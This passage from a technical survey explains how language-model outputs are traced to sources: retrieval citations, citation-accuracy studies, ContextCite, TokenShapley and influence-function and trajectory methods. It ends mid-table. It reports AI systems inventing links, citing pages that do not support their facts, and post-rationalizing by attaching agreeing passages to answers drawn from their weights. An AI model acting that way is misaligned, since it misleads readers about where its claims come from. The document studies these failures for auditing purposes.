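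Unrelated n-grams also share rows. About 100,000 merged tokens can form 10 billion pairs and a million billion triples, far more than the tables have rows. With eight tables, two n-grams are unlikely to share all their rows, but any single row may combine what the model learned from "a pinch of" with what it learned from an unrelated phrase. In *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, tables of about 1.7 million rows mixed frequent and rare n-grams so much that the lookups did more harm than good. *EngramEdit* (2026) avoids this problem when updating facts by leaving the original tables unchanged and storing each change under the exact n-gram.

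Lookup by n-gram narrows the search for sources a little. A passage produces gradients for a row only if it contains an n-gram that maps to that row, so someone with the corpus and the hash functions could list every passage that directly adjusted it. However, each adjustment was a gradient step that depended on all the earlier steps, so no one could divide the row's values exactly among the listed passages, and other passages would still have affected the row indirectly.

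Cheng and colleagues offer pictures of the gate as evidence that Engram recognises fixed phrases. The gate opens widely at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". But the model computes eight gate values for each token. The team showed the ones that best matched such phrases and noted that not all the others were interpretable. Even a clear picture would show only that the network used a vector, not what the vector contained.

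Experiments can reveal more about what a vector does. *STEM* (2026) uses tables with a separate vector for each token. When the researchers replaced the vector for "Spain" with the one for "Germany" and left the prompt unchanged, the model's top predictions closely resembled those for a prompt about Germany. This is good evidence that the vector affects what the model outputs about Spain, but the experiment doesn't show which documents shaped the vector.

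Cheng and colleagues similarly switched off Engram's output in a trained model. The model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but 93% on a reading test where the answers are in the prompt. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. For the 26.7-billion-parameter model, 29% would mean a TriviaQA score of about 15 instead of 50.7. The comparison model, which never had such tables, scored 48.8. Evidently the network came to rely on the tables during training, but would have stored most of the same facts in its weights if it had been trained without them. The team acknowledges that switching off a component the network trained with can distort the results.

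## Answers that cite retrieved documents

Assistants that answer with links usually get their documents as plain text in the prompt, not through a count table or datastore inside the predictor. This design is known as *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, and it needs no change to the network. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested a typical system, which works in four steps:

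1. A search program finds the 30 passages of Wikipedia, each about 100 tokens long, that best match the question by BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace also uses. A second program re-ranks them and keeps the top five.
2. The system puts the five passages into the prompt with the question.
3. The language model, Cohere's Command R+, predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer.
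4. It writes the answer again with citations, as in "The Emperor Penguin [0] is the tallest".

The network predicts the marker "[0]" in the same way as it predicts the word "tallest", so a citation can be wrong like any other claim in the output. In a kNN-LM, a neighbour is on the list because its weight went into the probability, and an auditor can repeat the sum to check. The marker "[0]" has no such connection to the computation that produced "tallest".

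The prompt contains the retrieved passages, so if the developer logs it, an auditor can see which ones the model had available. Asking the same question again is a poor substitute for a log, because the sources may change. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that earlier studies of citation accuracy did not check whether repeated runs cite the same sources.

Some systems add citations only after the model has finished its answer, by searching for documents that match it. Those citations can't show how the model arrived at the answer.

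### Existence, support and reliance

An auditor can ask whether a cited document exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model relied on it, meaning that the output would have been different without it. Support is the corroborative relation defined earlier. Reliance is a causal relation, but to a document in the prompt rather than one in the training data.

An example from Wallat's team passes the second test but can fail the third. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the prompt contains a document that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document, which fully supports the answer. But if the model would have given the same answer from its weights alone, it didn't rely on the document. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*, where the model answers from its weights and then attaches a passage that agrees.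 The output looks the same as that of a model that took the answer from the document.

A reader can still use the document to check that Berlin is the capital, but someone who wants to correct the system can't change the answer by editing or removing the document.

Conversely, a model sometimes relies on a passage that doesn't support its statement, as when it misreads the passage and writes something false.

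### Links that lead nowhere

Existence is the easiest of the three to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected 53,090 web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links didn't work. For 3% to 13%, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date either, so the page probably never existed. (Some may have been real pages that the archive missed.)

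OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had 10.1% dead links, but about two thirds of those pages had once existed. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. Google's deep research agent cited the most pages, 113 per question, and had the highest share of apparently invented links.

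Rao's team then gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a tool that checks links, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but in a sample of these, nearly nine in ten were live or blocked. Invented links are therefore a largely solvable problem, at least for models that use the tool competently; a smaller model kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

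### Measuring support

The "According to this document" test of Rashkin and colleagues, called *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS), became a standard way to judge whether a document supports a statement. Human annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, and only then whether the document supports it.

Even careful annotators face borderline cases. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source supports the statement only for a reader who knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all the times are for the cinema versions.

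Later studies often use a second model instead of annotators to judge whether the document implies the statement. They report *citation precision*, the share of citations that support their statements, and *citation recall*, the share of all statements that their citations fully support. For example, an answer might make four statements and cite one document for each of three. If two of those documents fully support their statements, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. An auditor needs both figures because a system can raise its precision by citing documents only for statements that are easy to support.

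Recent results vary widely by task. In an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries above its search results, one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources (Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*).

Long research reports do much worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. A program extracted each citation with the statement it was meant to support and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the statement and whether it supported the facts. The table shows the results for five of the models.

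| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For three of the five models, the pages linked in these reports fail to support the specific facts more than half the time. A reader who clicks on a link may well take the page as confirmation anyway, because it is almost always real and about the right subject.

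When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

The scoring was strict, which probably explains part of the gap between these figures and the one for AI Overviews. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. This rule has more chances to go wrong in a longer report. These models now have successors, so the ranking is more dated than the general pattern.

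Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and an error can enter at any stage. An auditor who looks only at the final report can see that a citation is wrong, but not whether the error came from the agent that read the page or the one that wrote the summary. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore samples sentences from each agent's output in three open-source systems and checks them separately.

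### Planting words to test reliance

Wallat's team tested whether Command R+ relies on the passages it cites, which none of these figures measures. Using questions that people had typed into Google, they took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a passage gives it no information about which penguin is tallest, so a citation to that passage suggests that the model matches words instead of citing what it used.

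The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the team chose the passage at random. The rate was 57% for passages the model had classified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else. The new answers repeated the original phrase only 63% to 70% of the time, and the citation rates seem to cover only those answers.

The paper's abstract overstates this result in saying that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% is how often a planted phrase led to a citation, and ordinary prompts contain no planted phrases. The 55% has a further problem, because a model that already cites a passage for one statement may well cite it again without any planting.

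Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

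For passages that the model had not cited before, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% of cases on a set about other web text. The four planted words must have caused every move. Deleting them restores the original prompt exactly, and because the model always chose its most probable token, it would then give its original answer again.

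The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but the rate without the planted words was 100%, because the researchers had picked only passages that the model cited. The rate was 11% to 20% when they counted only citations attached to the planted statement.

Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained this way from the same Qwen model, and none cited more reliably than the original. One was slightly worse on the web text, at 5.9% instead of 2.9%. The test could have missed a change of a few percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, the result makes sense, because rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalize wrong citations.

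It's less clear where the answer itself came from when a citation moves. The model may have taken Ledger's name from its weights or from the Ledger article, then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading, that a model told to use the passages could be following instructions when it cites the altered one, since that passage does contain the words of the answer. The test is good evidence that citation markers depend on surface wording, but it doesn't show how often answers come from the weights.

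### Removing passages from the prompt

A more direct test of reliance is to remove a passage and see how the probability of the answer changes. Anyone with the weights and the prompt can do this. It is far easier than removing a document from the training data, because it only requires running the model again with a shorter prompt, not retraining it.

Removing one passage at a time has a weakness, which a small invented example shows. Two passages both say that a museum closes at six, and someone asks for the closing time:

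| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "six" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Only the first | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Only the second | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Removing either passage alone lowers them by only 0.21, so each one seems unimportant, but removing both makes the answer very unlikely. This is the same problem of interchangeable documents, but here testing every combination takes little compute.

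With 98 sentences in the prompt, there are too many combinations to test. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore test a random selection. Their program keeps or drops each sentence with equal chance, computes the probability of the original answer, and repeats this, for example, 32 times. It then fits a formula that gives each sentence a fixed weight:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

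Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method pushes most scores to zero, and usually only a handful of sentences affect any one statement, so 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences.

In the museum example, an ordinary fit to all four rows gives each passage a score of 2.57, the difference between the average log-odds with and without it. ContextCite would therefore identify both passages. But the formula adds the passages' effects, which are not additive here, so it predicts a probability of 0.69 with one passage in the prompt, when the real figure is 0.88.

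Real prompts often fit the formula better. On questions and news summaries, with two small models from 2024, ContextCite predicted the effects of removing sentences well, and it matched or beat the alternatives with only 32 runs. One alternative used the network's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each position draws on the others. It worked nearly as well for one model but poorly for the other. ContextCite was also tested on *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page to take over the answer, and it ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

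In the Berlin example, the scores would all be close to zero, and an auditor could correctly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the prompt. But the network may still have used the document, even though its weights could have supplied the same answer.

#### Scores for single words

A sentence can contain several facts, and an auditor may care about just one date or name. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores individual tokens of the prompt. Each token's score is its Shapley value, the average gain from adding that token, taken over all orders in which the tokens could be added. Computing this with the network would take far too many runs, so the method uses a small substitute that predicts each token of the answer as a kNN-LM's datastore would, but from the prompt alone.

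Suppose the answer contains "six" and the three nearest positions, from closest to farthest, carry "six", "nine" and "six". In the simplest version, which the team used in its experiments, only the closest available position counts. The stand-in scores 1 if that position carries "six" and 0 otherwise. Adding the first position raises the score in five of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 5/6. The third raises the score only when it is added before the other two, which happens in two orders, so its value is 1/3. The second never raises the score and lowers it in one order, so its value is −1/6. The values add up to 1, the score with all three in place.

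These values are exact only for the stand-in. The method never removes anything from the network's prompt, so it provides no direct evidence of what the network relied on. With Llama 3, TokenShapley picked the passage that human annotators had marked as the source 92.5% of the time on one test and 82.2% on another, compared with 83.9% and 70.8% for a method based on the similarity of internal states. Those tests measure agreement with people about where a fact is stated, which is closer to showing that a passage supports the answer than that the network relied on it.

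On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original summary fell. It fell by 1.01 with TokenShapley's scores and by 1.38 with scores from ContextCite using 64 runs. This test favors ContextCite, which fits its scores to the effects of removal, but those effects are also what an auditor testing reliance wants to know.

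### Training a model to cite its training data

All these methods concern documents in the prompt. When a model answers from its weights, it has no list of passages to cite. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to name the training document behind such an answer.

They wrote 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about several invented people, and gave every document an identifier. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these texts with the identifiers included. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and add the right identifier, and tested it on the other half. When the model answered correctly, its first choice among tens of thousands of documents was right 47.3% of the time.

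The identifier's position in the training text mattered a lot. Putting it once at the start or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. An alternative with less overhead was to put the identifier at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before giving it. Each document also had to be included several times, with its sentences in a different order.

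The identifiers contained the first letters of people's surnames, which could have revealed the answer. When random eight-digit numbers replaced them, accuracy fell only to 39.8%, so the model had mostly learned to link facts to documents.

In this experiment, each fact appeared in only one document and the people were fictitious, so the document that supported an answer was also the only one the model could have learned it from. This avoids the hardest problem for an auditor, which is that real corpora repeat facts in many places, so a document can support an answer without being the model's source for it.

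Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real documents from Wikipedia, scientific papers and web pages, plus some newly written ones, and used titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each document hardly helped. They then had another model write questions and answers about the documents, some asking what a named document says and others asking for a fact together with its source. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these as well raised its citation precision considerably:

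| Source of the questions | Title at the end of the document | With added questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Newly written documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The added text was seven times as long as the original documents. Precision was still rising when the team tried 16 times as much, so these figures are not an upper limit. Without such training, GPT-4.1's answers to the science questions averaged 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but it never named the right paper. It was much better at naming the right Wikipedia article, at 23.0%, partly because an article's title is often the name of the thing the question is about.

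About two thirds of the citations were still wrong in the best case. The model could cite only titles from the corpus, so every document it named existed. Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the answer or was the one the question came from. They didn't test whether the document had caused the answer. A model can learn a fact from a forum post and cite a Wikipedia article that also contains it, and deleting the article from the training data might then leave the answer unchanged.

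## Estimating which training data shaped an output

A developer can test whether a document caused an output by removing the document from the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the output's probability under the two models. This experiment works for any model, but repeating it for every document in a large corpus would take far too much computation. Researchers have therefore developed *training-data attribution* methods, which estimate the result from the original model or its training run.

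### Why retraining is seldom an option

An auditor can test whether a suspected document shaped an output by retraining the model without it. Without a particular document in mind, the auditor would have to repeat this for every document, and the data that OLMoTrace searches contain 3.2 billion. Researchers can use the same training runs to test many documents, though this is practical only for small models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of their data, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

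Random variation between runs adds to the cost. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction f̂ about a retrained model's output f into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, which is variation between training runs that no method can predict from the data. Suppose the probability of "salt" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. To detect a drop of 0.022 at two standard errors, a developer needs about seven runs with the recipe book and seven without it. Detecting a drop of 0.001 would take 3,200 of each.

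Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing all the random choices. The developer repeats the run with the same starting parameters and batches, but removes a document by giving it a weight of zero. Any change in the output then comes from removing the document, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This suits an auditor, because a complaint is usually about one released model, not the average of all the models the developer might have trained. However, only someone with a complete record of the run can do it.

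### The influence function on counts

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training document counted slightly less, rather than if it were removed. The effect of this smaller change is easier to find because we can calculate it with calculus, without retraining the model.

In the recipe example, giving the book a weight of 1 + ε changed the probability of "salt" to p(ε) = (30 + 5ε)/(100 + 10ε). Its slope at ε = 0 is

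$$p'(0) = \frac{5 - 0.30 \times 10}{100} = 0.02$$

At the average rate of 30 in 100, the book's ten contexts would contain three occurrences of "salt". They contain five, and dividing the surplus of two by the 100 total contexts gives a slope of 0.02. Removing the book means setting ε to −1, so the first-order estimate is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. The exact answer is 25/90 ≈ 0.278.

The estimate is slightly too low because it leaves out the change in the total, which shrinks from 100 contexts to 90. It is 90% of the true drop, and the missing 10% equals the book's share of the contexts. For a document with one context in a million, the error would be negligible.

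### The general formula

A neural network has no counts to adjust, but it does have a loss that training tries to minimise. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied a classic result from statistics to such models. If the parameters minimise the average loss over n training examples, removing example z changes the loss on an output by approximately

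$$\frac{1}{n}\; \nabla L(\text{output})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

From right to left, the terms are:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one number per parameter, showing how fast that loss rises as the parameter increases. Training on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes how steeply the average training loss curves around the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse converts the missing push into a distance. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, but in a flat direction a single example can move them a long way.
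- ∇L(output) converts that movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the output.

The recipe example has one parameter, the probability p. The average loss is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p), and its second derivative at p = 0.30 is 1/(0.3 × 0.7) = 4.76. The gradient of the book's total loss is −(5 − 3)/(0.3 × 0.7) = −9.52. Removing the book therefore changes p by (1/100) × (−9.52/4.76) = −0.02, the same as before.

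Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 55,000 images. They took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one test image and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

They also showed that leaving out the Hessian can make harmful training examples look helpful. In a classifier that tells 1s from 7s, the estimate without the Hessian relied on raw similarity, so every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a particular 7. Many of them actually made that 7 harder to recognise because, as inputs to the model, they were very different from it.

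### Making the formula affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang approximate the inverse by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by lists of numbers, which a program can do without building the full Hessian. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient, but for large networks the process can take thousands of steps.

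*EK-FAC* approximates the Hessian instead, treating each layer separately. At a single token, a layer's gradient is a product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC summarises in a small table how each list varies over the training data, then combines the two tables as if the lists varied independently. It corrects the result by measuring how much the real gradients vary along each direction the tables define. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 281 trillion entries, while the two tables together have 34 million.

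This made it possible to apply influence functions to a 52-billion-parameter model in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The largest models they had been applied to before were image models with 300 million parameters. The method still requires a gradient for every training passage examined, so the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also left out the attention layers. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523, though that model had only about 1.6 million parameters.

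*TRAK*, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This random projection roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, and the curvature table for the shorter lists is small enough to invert directly. To reduce noise, TRAK averages its scores over several models or checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters).

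Another approach avoids computing gradients for the training examples. The influence formula gives the same number if the output and the training example are swapped, because the Hessian is symmetric. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the output. They train one copy of the finished model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, for ten steps each. They then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies, which only requires running both copies over the corpus. However, the score ignores the sign of the difference, so a passage that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

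### Following the training run

The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a language model before that. Trajectory methods drop this assumption and follow the steps that training took.

The simplest is *TracIn*. A gradient step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, it therefore lowers the loss on the output by η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over a number of checkpoints:

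$$\sum_{t} \eta_t\; \nabla L(\text{output};\, \theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z;\, \theta_t)$$

TracIn ignores the effect of each step on later steps. *Unrolling* includes it. In the notation of Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, slightly simplified, leaving example z out of the update at step s of a run with T steps changes the final loss on the output by about

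$$\eta_s\; \nabla L(\text{output};\, \theta_T)^{\top} \left[\, \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(z;\, \theta_s)$$

Each factor in the brackets shows how one later step changes the push from example z. With a single parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the factor is 0.8, so 11% of the push is left after ten steps. If the curvature is −2, as it can be in a neural network, the factor is 1.2 and the push grows sixfold over the same ten steps.

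This formula is closely related to the influence function. If training uses the same example at every step and the curvature is a constant positive number h, the remaining pushes add up to η(1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …) = 1/h, which is the inverse Hessian for one parameter. The influence function therefore describes a long training run near a minimum. Unrolling can also describe short runs.

Computing the product requires a Hessian for every training step, so most methods approximate the product. SOURCE, from Juhan Bae and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the Hessian as constant within each.

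MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. It gives every training example a weight and treats the whole training run as one long function from those weights to the loss on the output. The program then works backwards through the run:

1. It computes how the loss on the output depends on the final parameters.
2. It loads the parameters and the batch from the previous step, and computes how each example's weight in that batch affected the output through that step.
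3. It works out how the output depends on the parameters before that step, and moves back another step.
4. At the start of the run, it adds up each example's effects.

Storing the parameters from every step would take too much space, so the program keeps a few checkpoints and recomputes the rest. In practice, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The program has to repeat it for each output, but each run gives a slope for every training example. Even an exact slope is only an approximation. For the recipe book, it gives 0.28 rather than 0.278.

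### Testing predictions by retraining

Researchers test attribution methods by removing random groups of examples, because no one can retrain a model separately for every document removed. They pick, say, 300 random subsets that each contain 1% of the training data, and retrain the model without each one. For a given output, the method predicts each retrained model's loss by adding up the estimated effects of the removed examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, usually averaged over many outputs. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

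Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC this way on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained it to follow instructions by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and fixed all the random choices. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. On some tests, the other methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, so an auditor could at best use them to rank examples, not to estimate each example's effect.

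MAGIC's main weakness is the cost of handling many outputs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce it by sharing backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so one pass can compute the influences on any weighted mixture of outputs for the price of one. From a limited number of mixtures, the program then estimates the influences on each separate output. They tested this by fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 pieces of children's stories and attributing 500 outputs:

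| Backward passes for 500 outputs | Score, 1% of data removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| 50 | 0.393 | 0.395 |

Cutting the computation fivefold lowers the score by nearly half. The mixtures that best reconstruct the influences overall also do worse on this test, because they favour outputs with large influences over the rest. An auditor who cares about one output is probably better off running a separate backward pass for it.

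These are the best scores available for language models, but they come from fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining. Removing more data also makes MAGIC less accurate in some settings. When Chen's team trained an image classifier from scratch, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 with 1% of the training data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed.

An auditor is more likely to ask about the documents at the top of the ranking than about a random group. Berdoz and colleagues tested the effect of removing top-ranked passages, using a small model they had trained on 2 million tokens of literature. For each of four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and retrained the model from scratch. Removing these passages raised the loss on the generated text more than removing passages chosen by BM25 or two other methods. This is the right experiment, but four texts are too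 few to show how reliable the method is.

### Where trajectory estimates go wrong

Deng and colleagues looked for the sources of error in trajectory methods. They left each example out of a single update and let the rest of the run continue, which is a narrower test than removing the example from the training data.

The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong training algorithm. Most trajectory methods assume that each step is proportional to the gradient, as in Bengio's network. Modern developers mostly use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides one by the square root of the other. An example therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng's team derived a version of unrolling, *AdamW-influence*, that follows both. The table shows its rank correlation with the actual effects:

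| Model and training text | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient steps | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order (linear) approximation. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, which makes the approximation less accurate, and the errors build up over later steps. In tests on small image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly if the model had seen them just before the end of training, but much less accurately if it had seen them early on. This is a problem for auditing pretraining, where most documents are followed by many thousands of further steps.

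The team also estimated the error for each example without retraining. On the image classifiers, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. If the method works equally well for language models, auditors could use it to identify which influence scores to distrust.

### Objections and replies

Critics have questioned whether influence estimates are meaningful for neural networks, partly because the original theory needs a *convex* loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A network's loss has many valleys, and training may stop at a point that isn't a minimum, where the curvature is negative in some directions. The inverse Hessian then gives effects the wrong sign in those directions. Koh and Liang replace the loss around the stopping point with a bowl-shaped approximation. A common way to do this is *damping*, which adds a constant to the curvature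 in every direction. Trajectory methods don't need a minimum, so they avoid this problem.

They still need training to respond smoothly to changes in the data. If doubling a tiny change in an example's weight does not roughly double its effect, a slope predicts very little. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures fail this condition. Developers can often find a smoother variant of the procedure, or train normally for a few hundred steps and estimate the influence of only the data that come afterwards. But a score of 0.97 on a suitable run doesn't show that MAGIC would work on a run set up without attribution in mind.

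In 2021, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues made a more empirical objection in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* summarises the evidence as showing that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the effect of actually changing the training data.

Juhan Bae and colleagues responded in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) by reinterpreting influence functions as an approximation of what would happen if the developer adjusted the finished model to give the example less weight, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and outputs. This question is more local than the original one and leaves out how the document affected the course of training, including any abrupt reorganisation of the network. The 52-billion-parameter study checked EK-FAC against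 this local response and left open how well the response matches real training.

This reply defends the mathematics but weakens the claim an auditor can make. A high EK-FAC score is evidence that nudging the model away from a document would make the output less likely, but not good evidence that the output would have been different if the model had never trained on the document. An auditor can still use the score to choose, with little compute, which documents to test directly, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Luo and colleagues.

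Influence estimates also depend on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares several gradient-based methods on the same fine-tuned models, and their rankings of the training data agree only moderately. An auditor who reports an influence score should therefore name the method that produced it.

#### Groups of documents

Many disputes concern a group of documents, such as all copies of an article or all of one author's works. Influence methods usually predict a group's effect by adding up its members' effects. Matlin and colleagues warn that this sum does not equal the effect of removing the group.

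Even in a model based on counts, adding the estimated effects of single documents can misjudge the effect of removing them together. Suppose "salt" follows 30 of 100 contexts, and five recipe books each contain 10 of those contexts, with "salt" after 5 of its 10. Removing one book lowers the probability of "salt" by an estimated 0.02, so the sum predicts that removing all five lowers it from 0.30 to 0.20. The probability actually falls to 5/50 = 0.10, which is twice the predicted drop. More accurate estimates for the single books would hardly help, because adding the five exact effects still predicts a probability of 0.189.

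Adding up individual influences works even less well for duplicates. In the earlier example of a context found only in two copies of a web page, each copy has an influence of exactly zero, so their sum is zero regardless of what removing both would do.

MAGIC predicted the effect of removing groups of documents almost perfectly by adding up the documents' influence scores, but those groups were random. If a developer removes a random 5% of the data, both copies of a page that appears twice disappear only about once in 400 trials. Random groups therefore almost never test the case an auditor would care about most, the removal of every document that could have taught the model the same thing. For a specific group, the developer can use influence scores to decide whether a test is worthwhile, but should then retrain the model without the whole group.

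### Accuracy and cost at larger scale

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that makes several of these methods faster. It can attach to a developer's existing training program and record each example's gradient during training. It stores a layer's gradient either in full or as the two short lists it is made from, whichever needs less computation, and the scores are the same either way. On average, the library is 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

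The team compared methods on three language models, each trained further on 512 sequences of 128 tokens. For each of 50 sequences, they repeated the training without it and measured how the loss changed on 64 other texts. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the actual changes, and the time the method took to attribute all 64 texts on one graphics processor. A dash means the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed, or could not run with the model's training program.

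| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
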